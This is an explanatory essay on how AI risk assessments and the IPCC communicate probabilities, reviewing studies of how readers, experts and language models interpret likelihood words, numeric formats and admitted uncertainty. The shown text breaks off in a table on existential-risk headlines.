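There is a good argument that pressure from companies and governments would push AI risk assessments towards reassurance. Strict regulation would cost AI companies money, and governments that see AI as a contest with foreign rivals also have reason to dislike a report that calls for caution. The fossil fuel industry attacked IPCC scientists from outside, but AI companies can make their case politely as reviewers, and the writers may be reluctant to resist because they will need the companies' data again next year.

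Some of the 2026 Safety Report's text fits the argument that commercial pressure favours reassurance. The report no longer describes experts who consider loss of control likely as a separate group, and it gives no confidence grade for its claim that current systems cannot cause it. But commercial pressure does not always favour reassurance, since a company can benefit when people think its product is powerful. The report's clearest warning about biological weapons came from the companies' own tests.

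The opposite argument is that assessments overstate extreme outcomes, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives more pages to loss of control than to fraud and sexual abuse imagery, which already have many victims. A sceptical government could not make the writers cut a speculative passage.

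This argument is also weaker than it seems. Readers can't infer what more than 30 writers think from the chair's public views, and the writers' chapter on loss of control includes the sceptics' view. A harm that could be enormous may need more explanation than a familiar one, even if it is much less likely. The page count would be evidence of bias only if there were an agreed way to decide how many pages a risk should get.

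Nobody has to endorse every sentence of the Safety Report, so it can describe a minority view without adopting it. The UN panel, by contrast, worked by broad consensus. Experts who put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and at 20% could both sign its warning that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They could also both accept the IPCC's term "unlikely", which sounds reassuring rather than alarming but hides the same disagreement.

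Slow adjustment to a fast trend is enough to explain the reports' outdated statements about what AI can do, so they need not reflect "least drama", the tendency of scientists to understate alarming findings. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress, even though they answered individually and didn't have to sign a shared text or satisfy a government.

Assessments of harm contain little that can be checked. Jackson and colleagues found that work on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, and that researchers usually convey uncertainty through narrative or by exploring several scenarios instead of stating probabilities. The Safety Report could make it possible to test for understatement by publishing the changes that companies requested and having its writers record their own estimates anonymously before they agree on the wording. For now, governments have no sound basis for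 adjusting the AI reports' warnings up or down.

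## How readers interpret probability words

Authors who agree on a probability and pick the correct term from the IPCC's scale can still mislead readers, because many take the term to mean something else. People used verbal probabilities (words or phrases that express a chance, such as "unlikely" or "a small chance") long before the IPCC gave a few of them official ranges, and in experiments most readers still interpret them in their own way.

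### The pull towards 50%

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 people from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 assessment. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" in one. Participants used a slider to show the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest probabilities it could have meant.

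One group of 65 people saw only the sentences. Another 67 could also click to open the IPCC's table of ranges. The remaining 91 saw a numerical range beside the probability term in every sentence.

| Term | IPCC's range | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
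| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers did worst with "very unlikely". When the sentence gave no range, the median answer was one chance in three, the same as for "unlikely", even though the IPCC uses "very" to lower the ceiling from 33% to 10%. The table behind the button hardly helped, as only 7.5% of the people who could open it gave a range for "very unlikely" that fitted inside the IPCC's, compared with 4.6% of those who had no table.

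The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the misreadings. The researchers rewrote four sentences so that each term appeared equally often, and this produced some double negatives. One said it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who lost track of the negatives could easily have answered 90%. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Another "very unlikely" sentence was about an abrupt change in a major ocean circulation, the kind of outcome this report is concerned with.

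A much larger study in 2014 drew on almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises its results. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. Half of the study followed the IPCC's practice of supplying a separate table of probability ranges. In the other half, each term appeared with its range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

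| Term | Answers within the IPCC's range, table supplied | Answers within the IPCC's range, range in the sentence | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% | 10% |
| Average | 27% | 40% | 22% |

Averaged over four terms, 27% of answers matched the IPCC's meaning without the numbers and 40% did with them. These figures don't show that 40% of people understood everything they read, but they are widely repeated as shares of people, as in Verma, Howgego and Padma's report on the study for the news site SciDev.Net.

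The last column of the table shows how often someone picking numbers between 0 and 100 at random would land in the right range. Readers who had the IPCC's table did only a few percentage points better. This overstates their confusion, because an answer of 89% for "very likely" counts as a miss just as 20% does. The medians from 2009 are a better guide to how far off people are. They fall just outside the right range at the top of the scale and far outside it at the bottom.

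Readers' tendency to interpret probability words as closer to 50% matters much more for unlikely outcomes than for likely ones. Suppose a disaster would kill one million people. If authors write "very unlikely" and mean 5%, the expected loss is 50,000 deaths, but a reader who takes the term to mean 33% will expect 330,000, more than six times as many. If they write "very likely" and mean 95%, and the reader takes it to mean 86%, the expected loss falls from 950,000 to 860,000, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

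Budescu told SciDev.Net that he feared the IPCC's message "would be diluted". That is a fair worry about findings near the top of the scale, such as those on heatwaves, because readers underestimate high probabilities. But they overestimate the chance of an improbable catastrophe. These two studies don't establish how large the overestimate is for the rarest outcomes, because neither tested any term below "very unlikely".

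### Why the printed range is not enough

Even when the sentence included the range, most answers in the 2014 study fell outside it. Budescu suspects that people's own beliefs influenced their answers. The instructions stressed that the question was about what the authors meant, but someone convinced that an ice sheet will collapse may find it hard to report that the authors think otherwise.

Careless answers would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale, since nobody can answer below 0%. If 70% of readers correctly answered 5% and the other 30% clicked at random, averaging 50%, the overall average would be 18.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%). But a careless minority can't explain the 2009 result, in which the median answer for "very unlikely" was 17% and more than half of readers answered above the range's upper limit, even though they could see the range.

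Part of the problem may be the way the IPCC writes its low ranges. The only number in "less than 10%" is the top of the range, so readers who start from 10% and adjust a little will often end up too high. A 2009 study by Budescu and colleagues offers some evidence that narrower ranges help. Some participants saw a band five or ten percentage points wide instead of the IPCC's full range. Of the ranges they gave for the intended probability, 39% fell within the IPCC's limits, compared with 22% in the group that saw the full range.

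Budescu therefore wants a numerical range beside every term, which authors could narrow when the evidence allows. Besides reducing misreading, this would let them give a lower limit for rare outcomes, as in "very unlikely (1–5%)", whereas the IPCC's ranges for unlikely outcomes all start at zero. A later American survey by the same researchers found that people's ideology and views on climate change affected how they read the terms, but that adding the ranges helped whatever their views.

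The IPCC could also change its ranges to suit its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) used the numbers that Americans attach to the terms in everyday use to derive four non-overlapping ranges. They checked these ranges against the answers that Australian and British participants had given for IPCC sentences. About 40% of the answers matched the new ranges, while 26% matched the IPCC's.

Redefining the IPCC's probability terms to match how readers use them would be a poor choice for extreme outcomes. Budescu describes the range for "very unlikely" as much too narrow for ordinary usage, so matching it to readers would mean raising its upper limit. More answers would then count as correct partly because the range was wider, and the term would give a government less information. Removing the overlaps between ranges is a better idea, since authors could no longer describe a 0.5% chance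 as merely "unlikely".

### Severity

Under the IPCC's rules, "unlikely" means the same thing whether it describes a wet summer or the loss of an ice sheet, but readers interpret probability words differently depending on how bad the outcome is. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, summarise earlier experiments in which people assigned a term a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than a more neutral one. This makes sense in ordinary conversation, where people seldom mention a remote chance of disaster unless they think somebody should worry about it. In an assessment, it adds to the overestimation of rare catastrophes.

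Readers' interpretations of a probability word also depend on how common the event is. Most people would assign a higher probability to "a slight chance" of rain in Manchester than to "a slight chance" of snow in Cairo, because they combine the phrase with what they already know. Catastrophes are rare, so this effect should lower the probability readers infer. Loss of control over AI would be unprecedented, but it would also be extremely severe, which would raise their estimates. The experiments do not establish which effect would be stronger.

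Severity could lead readers to underestimate a danger in another way. According to Budescu and colleagues, Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag showed in 2003 that people who choose probability words interpret them differently from people who read them, and that the differences depend on how severe the event is. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public might therefore underestimate the IPCC's probabilities.

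Readers may discount probability words for severe outcomes if they expect writers to use stronger words for graver dangers. Someone who has often heard "likely" used for a frightening 30% risk will learn to discount it. IPCC authors have to use the same term for the same probability however bad the outcome, so a reader who corrects for exaggeration will underestimate the probability. An assessment could reduce this problem by stating next to the finding that its probability words do not depend on severity, which few readers would guess.

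### Language and culture

Harris and colleagues compared British and Chinese readers in two studies. They gave participants the IPCC's seven main terms without surrounding sentences and asked what probability an expert would mean by each. The first study used psychology students, 110 at University College London and 84 at Shandong Normal University. For the second, the researchers approached people in parks, 80 in London and 105 in the Chinese city of Jinan.

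| Term | IPCC's range | Chinese students, median | Chinese park visitors, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 50% | 50% |

The Chinese students typically took "likely" to mean as likely as not. The British students were closer to the IPCC's meaning for most terms, but only two of the 110 gave an answer inside the official range for all seven terms, and only 37% put the terms in the right order. None of the Chinese students matched all seven ranges, and 6% got the order right.

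The pattern was less consistent at the bottom of the scale. In the parks, British answers for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" were closer to 50% than Chinese ones, and significantly more of the Chinese readers put "very unlikely" in its official range. The researchers overheard one participant explain that she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. If other people made the same mistake, the IPCC's strongest term for a low probability sometimes makes readers think an outcome is likely.

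The Chinese edition of the 2007 assessment translated "unlikely" with a phrase that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave that phrase a probability of zero. A Chinese official could therefore have concluded that a danger with a one-in-four chance of happening was impossible.

Numbers keep their meaning in translation much better than probability words do. In the 2014 study, printing the numerical range beside the term brought interpretations in different languages closer together. The UN's AI panel has readers in every member state, so it has even more reason than a national body to give numbers in its sentences. Unlike the IPCC, it has no official definitions of probability terms for translators to convey.

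### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead people to think about different things. Consider how someone might finish each of these sentences:

- "There is a small chance that the dam will fail, because..."
- "It is unlikely that the dam will fail, because..."

Describing failure as having "a small chance" invites a reason for failure, such as a crack in the concrete, while calling it "unlikely" invites a reason for safety, such as a recent inspection. Psychologists use the term "directionality" for this tendency of a verbal probability to draw attention to an event happening or not happening. "A small chance" has a positive direction and "unlikely" a negative one, even if the speaker means 10% in both cases.

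Every IPCC term for a probability below about one third is a version of "unlikely", so an author who sticks to the scale can describe an improbable catastrophe only in words that suggest reasons why it won't occur. As the probability falls, the author has to add "very", "extremely" or "exceptionally", which strengthens the negative. This may not matter when the potential harm is small, but when it is enormous, a government needs to examine the reasons why the event might occur.

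Directionality therefore encourages readers to dismiss rare risks, while the pull towards 50% encourages them to overestimate the probability. The two effects need not cancel out, because the first influences what readers think about and the second influences the number they have in mind. An official could read "very unlikely" as 25%, far above the intended range, and still leave the meeting thinking about why nothing will go wrong.

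The direction also depends on which outcome the sentence describes. "Warming is unlikely to stay below 2°C" and "warming is likely to exceed 2°C" give the same forecast, but only the second draws attention to warming above 2°C. Authors who want to be neutral have to consider the whole sentence as well as the probability term.

In experiments that compared the IPCC's negative terms with positive ones, participants found the negative terms more useful for making a decision. But they trusted the positive terms more, and when a decision turned out badly, they placed less blame on people who had used positive terms to inform them. A negative term seems to give a clearer hint about what to do (ignore the risk), which helps unless the risk materialises. Such hints are a concern for an assessment that must not recommend a policy.

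Directionality also makes it hard to compare the climate and AI reports. The UN panel's warning that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" has a positive direction. If the panel's members had put the chance at 1% and used the IPCC's scale, they would have had to call it "exceptionally unlikely".

Readers may not remember the qualifier for long. *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* reports experiments in which participants studied statements labelled with words such as "improbable" or "impossible". Two days later, they rated those statements as more likely to be true than statements they had never seen. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people apparently take that ease as a sign of truth. A minister who reads that a catastrophe is improbable may therefore find it more believable two days later than if the report had never mentioned it. The studies did not use official risk assessments,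 but the result gives authors a reason to repeat the probability each time they mention the danger.

### Experts and officials

Most of these participants were members of the public, but assessments are mainly for officials and specialists. Training doesn't solve the problem, because people can understand probability without knowing what someone else means by "probably". *Interpretation of Dutch Articles Probability Phrases* compared lay readers with statisticians and found that the statisticians also disagreed about what the phrases meant, even in neutral contexts.

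The people who write IPCC reports should know the official meanings best. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed authors working on the sixth assessment and its special reports in 2018. The survey had 346 respondents, many of whom skipped questions. Among the physical scientists, 87% were familiar or very familiar with the 2010 guidance note, and 81% followed it always or very frequently. About half of the social scientists, life scientists and engineers followed it that often. The physical scientists' percentages are imprecise because they come from only 16 people.

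Kause and colleagues asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with either high or medium confidence. The participants saw these combinations on their own and in sentences from IPCC reports. One sentence described a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, as very unlikely this century.

The ranges that report writers gave for probability terms agreed only partly with the official ones. They gave wider ranges for findings with medium confidence than for those with high confidence, although the official range is the same for both. They also gave wider ranges when the term appeared in a real sentence. So the subject matter affects how even people who write these reports interpret the words.

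It is sensible to allow for a wider range of probabilities when the evidence is weaker. For a "very unlikely" outcome, though, there is little room to widen the range except upwards. An expert who reads "very unlikely (medium confidence)" may therefore allow for a chance well above 10%, while a colleague who follows the table exactly stops at 10%, and the guidance doesn't rule out either reading.

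Kause and colleagues also found that evidence affected authors' confidence more than agreement did. When authors imagined robust evidence with low agreement, 14% declined to give a confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high. Robust evidence with low agreement could become common in AI, where a large body of test results can leave experts as divided as before about what future systems will do.

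Intelligence agencies faced this problem decades before the IPCC existed. In 1951 American analysts reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, while the IPCC defines it as 0–10%. An official trained on the intelligence agencies' scale could therefore misread an IPCC finding of "very unlikely" as meaning 5–20%. An international AI assessment will have readers used to each scale, so using either vocabulary without printing the numbers would mislead some of them.

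Much less is known about how ministers and their advisers read these terms. SciDev.Net asked IPCC authors about the 2014 study. N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change. He argued that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current descriptions and that none had "raised any serious objection". Shreekant Gupta, who had coordinated the chapter on risk and uncertainty in the same volume, thought the IPCC should consider the findings carefully.

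Ravindranath's argument is weak, because people who misunderstand a familiar word don't usually notice. Budescu has long said that verbal probabilities create an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that others use the words as they do. Kent's colleagues raised no objection to "a serious possibility" either. The delegates may still understand the IPCC's scale better than the public does, since they spend days negotiating over it, but only a test would show whether they do.

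### "Cannot be ruled out"

The IPCC has used the phrase "cannot be ruled out" about sea-level rise, and AI companies have used a similar one about biological weapons. The phrase isn't on the IPCC's likelihood scale, so it has no official probability range. The closest evidence on how people interpret it comes from studies of "possible", which has the same logical meaning.

"Possible" is one of the least dependable probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reviews the research on human readers, including Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies. People broadly agree on the meaning of most of the 52 expressions in that synthesis, but they split into two camps on "possible", with one placing it near zero and the other near 50%. The average is about 37%, which few people in either camp would say matches their own interpretation.

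If readers treat "cannot be ruled out" in the same way, some will dismiss a danger and others will exaggerate it. Those who dismiss it take the phrase literally, to mean that the probability is above zero. Those who exaggerate it may reason that an expert would not have mentioned the outcome unless it was a serious possibility. Both readings are reasonable, and readers can't tell from the phrase which one the author intended. "Plausible", the word the International AI Safety Report uses for its four scenarios for 2030, is similarly ambiguous.

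### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise a long report instead of reading it. The chatbot may replace an official term with another word, or a number with a word, and the user sees only the result. Three sets of experiments published in 2026 measured how well language models handle such conversions, but none involved summarising an actual assessment.

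Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put a number on 11 probability expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions tended to be higher. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

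The gap also seemed about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence was too weak to be sure. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its user assumes, the user will underestimate the risk. For example, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may feel safer than the model's estimate justifies.

This conclusion depends on the human averages, which come from studies published by 1990. People who read "unlikely" in an IPCC sentence often assign it a high probability too, so the mismatch could be smaller in practice, or even be reversed.

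The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself by giving it a number, asking for a word to describe it, and later asking what number that word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 27 for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Answering 50% every time would have produced a smaller error than Mistral-7B's.

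An average error of 4.5 points would hardly matter for a 60% chance, but it could make a 1% risk appear more than five times as large. Petridis and colleagues drew their numbers from the whole range between 0 and 100, so few were very low, and the averages don't show how the models handle rare events.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, by Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), tested a task closer to reporting a risk. The researchers gave nine models lists of probability estimates on subjects including catastrophic floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, and asked them to choose one of the IPCC's seven main likelihood terms. GPT-5.4 was off by an average of eight percentage points, measured from the middle of the range for the term it chose. Most of the others, largely small open models, were off by 24 to 41 points.

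All nine models tended to choose terms that overstated the probability, the opposite of what Petridis and colleagues found. A user of the weaker models would therefore come away too worried. The models' choices did not differ consistently between high and low stakes, so in this respect they may be steadier than human readers, who interpret the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is severe.

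The models did much worse when describing how uncertain an estimate was. Given seven phrases between "completely certain" and "completely uncertain", they mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data showed. Even GPT-5.4 did this, and supplying the key figures directly did not help. These phrases differ from the IPCC's confidence levels, but a model that favors the middle of the scale might also turn both "low confidence" and "very high confidence" into something moderate. For an extreme outcome, the reader would then lose the main clue to how far the probability can be trusted.

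Models also use probability words about their own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions and tested whether these numbers predicted when a model's answers were correct. In seven of eight tests, they did to some extent. In the eighth, in which GPT-4o solved school mathematics problems, they predicted correctness worse than chance. Predictions improved when Duan and colleagues derived a separate set of meanings for each model from its record of right and wrong answers.

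A user who asks a chatbot whether a report's warning is serious may therefore have to interpret both the report's wording and the model's. Companies have released newer models since these experiments, and the best models tested already did far better than the small ones. But the lowest probability Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested was 5%, so even GPT-5.4's good result doesn't cover outcomes at the bottom of the IPCC's scale. Writers of an AI assessment could test some of these cases themselves before publication by asking the most popular chatbots to summarise the draft, then rewrite any sentence whose probability changes in the summary.

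## How readers respond to numbers, ranges and admitted uncertainty

Numbers give readers, translators and chatbots less room for error than words do. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read about risks in words alone gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words and numbers together. The gap was widest for low probabilities. This supports Budescu's proposal to print a range beside every probability term. But readers can know that a chance is 0.2% without any sense of whether that is large or small, and their impression depends partly on how the number is written.

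### Five ways to write 0.2%

| Format | A 0.2% chance | A 0.04% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Out of 100 | 0.2 in 100 | 0.04 in 100 |
| Out of 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.4 in 1,000 |
| Out of 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 in X | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

People react differently to the same risk when it is written in different formats. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, surveyed British adults in the summer of 2020. In one experiment, participants saw five risks of dying from the disease, from 0.1% to 20%, and rated each on a 100-point slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Each person saw only one format. For the four larger risks, ratings were about 10 points higher for "x in 100" than for percentages, 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x".

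In Freeman and colleagues' experiment, the format mattered least at 0.1%, the only risk below 1% that they tested. They suspect that "1 in x" has less effect as x grows, so we can learn little from their experiment about how people would react to a risk of one in 100,000.

Part of the effect came from people comparing one risk with another. At 1%, the "1 in x" and "x in 100" groups both read "1 in 100", yet the first group rated it as riskier. The difference disappeared among people who saw the 1% risk before any of the others. Readers are likely to make the same comparisons when an assessment lists several dangers. Stating every risk out of 10,000 makes these comparisons easier because a bigger number always means a bigger risk, whereas with "1 in x" readers have to remember that 1 in 2,500 is a smaller chance than 1 in 500.

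Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed health research published up to 2020. In 16 of 22 findings, "1 in X" made a risk seem larger or more worrying, and they rate this evidence as strong. They also find strong evidence that people react the same way to percentages and to rates such as "2 in 1,000", which conflicts with the British experiment. This conflict is unresolved. The British participants may have treated the slider as a ruler and put 5% near the 5 mark, but people who answered on an 11-point scale instead gave similar ratings for all but the highest risk.

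The effect also occurs outside health and when real money is at stake. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* found it for immigration figures. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave 1,039 people £1 each and a choice between a small certain loss and a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. When the certain loss was 5p, the two options were equally good on average, but fewer people gambled when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The same happened at 6p, where gambling was the better option on average, but not at 7p. The format seems able to change a decision only when the options are close in value, so it would matter most to a government whose threshold for acting is near the reported probability.

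Nobody has fully explained why a risk seems larger when written as "1 in X". Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people visualise such ratios more easily. But older experiments suggest the opposite effect. When drawing a red jelly bean wins, people tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans in 100 to one with 3 in 10, as if the larger number of winning beans improved their chances. By that logic, 20 in 10,000 should seem likelier than 1 in 500. Pighin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established when each effect is stronger.

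### What the number refers to

Writers should also give the period and population that a probability refers to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whose chance it is. Its preferred wording is "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

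If an assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe without the period it covers, readers could badly misjudge the risk. A 0.2% chance each year comes to 9.5% over 50 years (1 − 0.998⁵⁰) if the years are independent, which is about 50 times as high as a 0.2% chance over the whole 50 years.

A frequency such as "20 in 10,000" makes sense for patients, but not for a one-off catastrophe, which has no obvious population to count. Authors could explain that if experts gave this probability to 10,000 separate dangers, they would expect about 20 to happen. That is clear enough, but it may suggest a track record that experts on extreme outcomes do not have.

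### Familiar risks and weak numeracy

The people Freeman and colleagues interviewed disliked most attempts to explain a small risk from COVID-19 by comparing it with a familiar one, and accepted only seasonal flu as similar enough. Showing participants the risk from flu then made no significant difference to whether they would worry more about COVID-19 than about flu. They preferred to see the COVID-19 risks of people of various ages, but such comparisons have no obvious equivalent for a danger that would affect everyone at once.

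Comparisons may still influence people a great deal, and the lightning example may partly explain the Forecasting Research Institute's very low "1 in X" estimates of extinction risk. Comparing a catastrophe with lightning may make it seem negligible, and comparing it with a car crash may make it seem routine. Coin tosses have fewer associations, and a risk of just under 0.2% could be described as the chance of nine heads in a row (1 in 512). Freeman and colleagues did not test this kind of comparison.

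Small numbers are even harder to understand for people with weak numeracy. In the final experiment by Freeman and colleagues, each extra point on an eight-point numeracy test multiplied the odds of correctly reporting the displayed risk by about 1.8. Less numerate people also thought the risks were higher. Participants who saw a 2% risk had about three times the odds of giving the right percentage as those who saw 0.01%, while those who saw 0.1% did hardly better than the 0.01% group.

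Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages and adding the number out of 10,000 for balance, because a percentage tends to make a risk seem smaller and a number out of 10,000 tends to make it seem larger. Authors following this advice would write "0.2% (20 in 10,000)".

The IPCC's guidance also suggests giving both the chance of harm and the chance of avoiding it. The British results are a reason not to give only the chance of avoiding it. People who saw how many patients would survive were less concerned about risky activities than people who saw how many would die. They also had about half the odds of correctly reporting the number out of 10,000, perhaps because news reports had made death figures more familiar. "A 99.8% chance that no catastrophe occurs" could therefore be more reassuring and harder to understand than "a 0.2% chance of catastrophe".

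### Ranges, vague warnings and trust

Assessment writers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five British experiments on this question, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

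| What participants read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the verbal warning reduced trust significantly. Across the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. A range barely affected trust in the source, and a warning lowered it slightly. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment trusted the figure equally whether or not it came with a range. People's views on immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty in migration statistics.

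The warning that a number could be "somewhat higher or lower" is too vague to show how far off it might be, so it is reasonable for readers to rely on the number less. These results therefore don't show that readers penalize people for being honest about uncertainty. No format significantly increased trust, however.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a number, participants thought the number was about as uncertain as before. Without context, people apparently notice that there is a range but not how wide it is. Even the widest range in that experiment stayed within 10% of the estimate, whereas the top of a range for an extreme outcome, such as 0.12–20%, can be many times the bottom. Readers might notice a difference of that size, but the experiment didn't test ranges that wide.

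In another experiment, people who saw a range without a central estimate trusted the figures less, by about half a point out of seven. A range with a central estimate did not significantly reduce trust. This is a problem for assessments of AI risk, because experts who can defend a range for the probability of a catastrophe often can't defend a central estimate.

All these experiments concerned present or past facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) cites a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility. But van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. They also left warnings about the quality of the evidence, such as the IPCC's "low confidence", to later research.

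### Best cases, worst cases and the unknown

In 2019, Lauren Howe and colleagues tested sea-level forecasts on a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. One group read that the sea would rise about 4 feet over the next 100 years. A second group also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the group that read both cases than in the group that read only the central estimate. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust.

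Howe, in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, adds that people who read both the best and worst cases considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects of sea-level rise worse "in unpredictable ways". This eliminated the gain and lowered the share with high trust to 4.9 points below the level for the central estimate alone. Neither figure is precise. If the six groups were equal in size, each had just under 200 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The storm passage also introduced a new danger, so the extra bad news may have caused some of the drop.

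The IPCC's 2021 finding on sea level resembles the message that did worst, because it gives a range and then adds that a larger rise "cannot be ruled out". Howe suggests that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that can be bounded and avoid overwhelming people with factors nobody can quantify. That may be good advice for a press release, but the part nobody can quantify is often the most important finding in an assessment of extreme outcomes. An assessment that left it out to protect readers' trust would not deserve that trust.

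Leaving out uncertainty might not protect trust for long. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines. When participants learned that a vaccine worked less well than an official had told them, their trust in the official generally fell, but it fell less if the first message had admitted uncertainty. This is a strong practical argument for admitting doubt early in assessments of AI, because their statements about capability can be out of date within months.

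Sources may lose more credibility by openly disagreeing than by being vague. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a set of experiments from 2025, participants rated the credibility of sources who gave information about a medicine's effectiveness. On average, sources who contradicted each other scored 38 out of 100, and sources who gave ambiguous information scored 49. When the sources were doctors, the scores were 51 and 62. Reporting that some experts estimate 0.12% and others 20% could therefore make all of them seem less credible. But a minister who discovers the disagreement later has more reason to feel misled than one who was told about it in the report.

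### Alarm and crowding out

Some critics object to publicising extreme outcomes at all. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

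*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, were 3,000 Americans in the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

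The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
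| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

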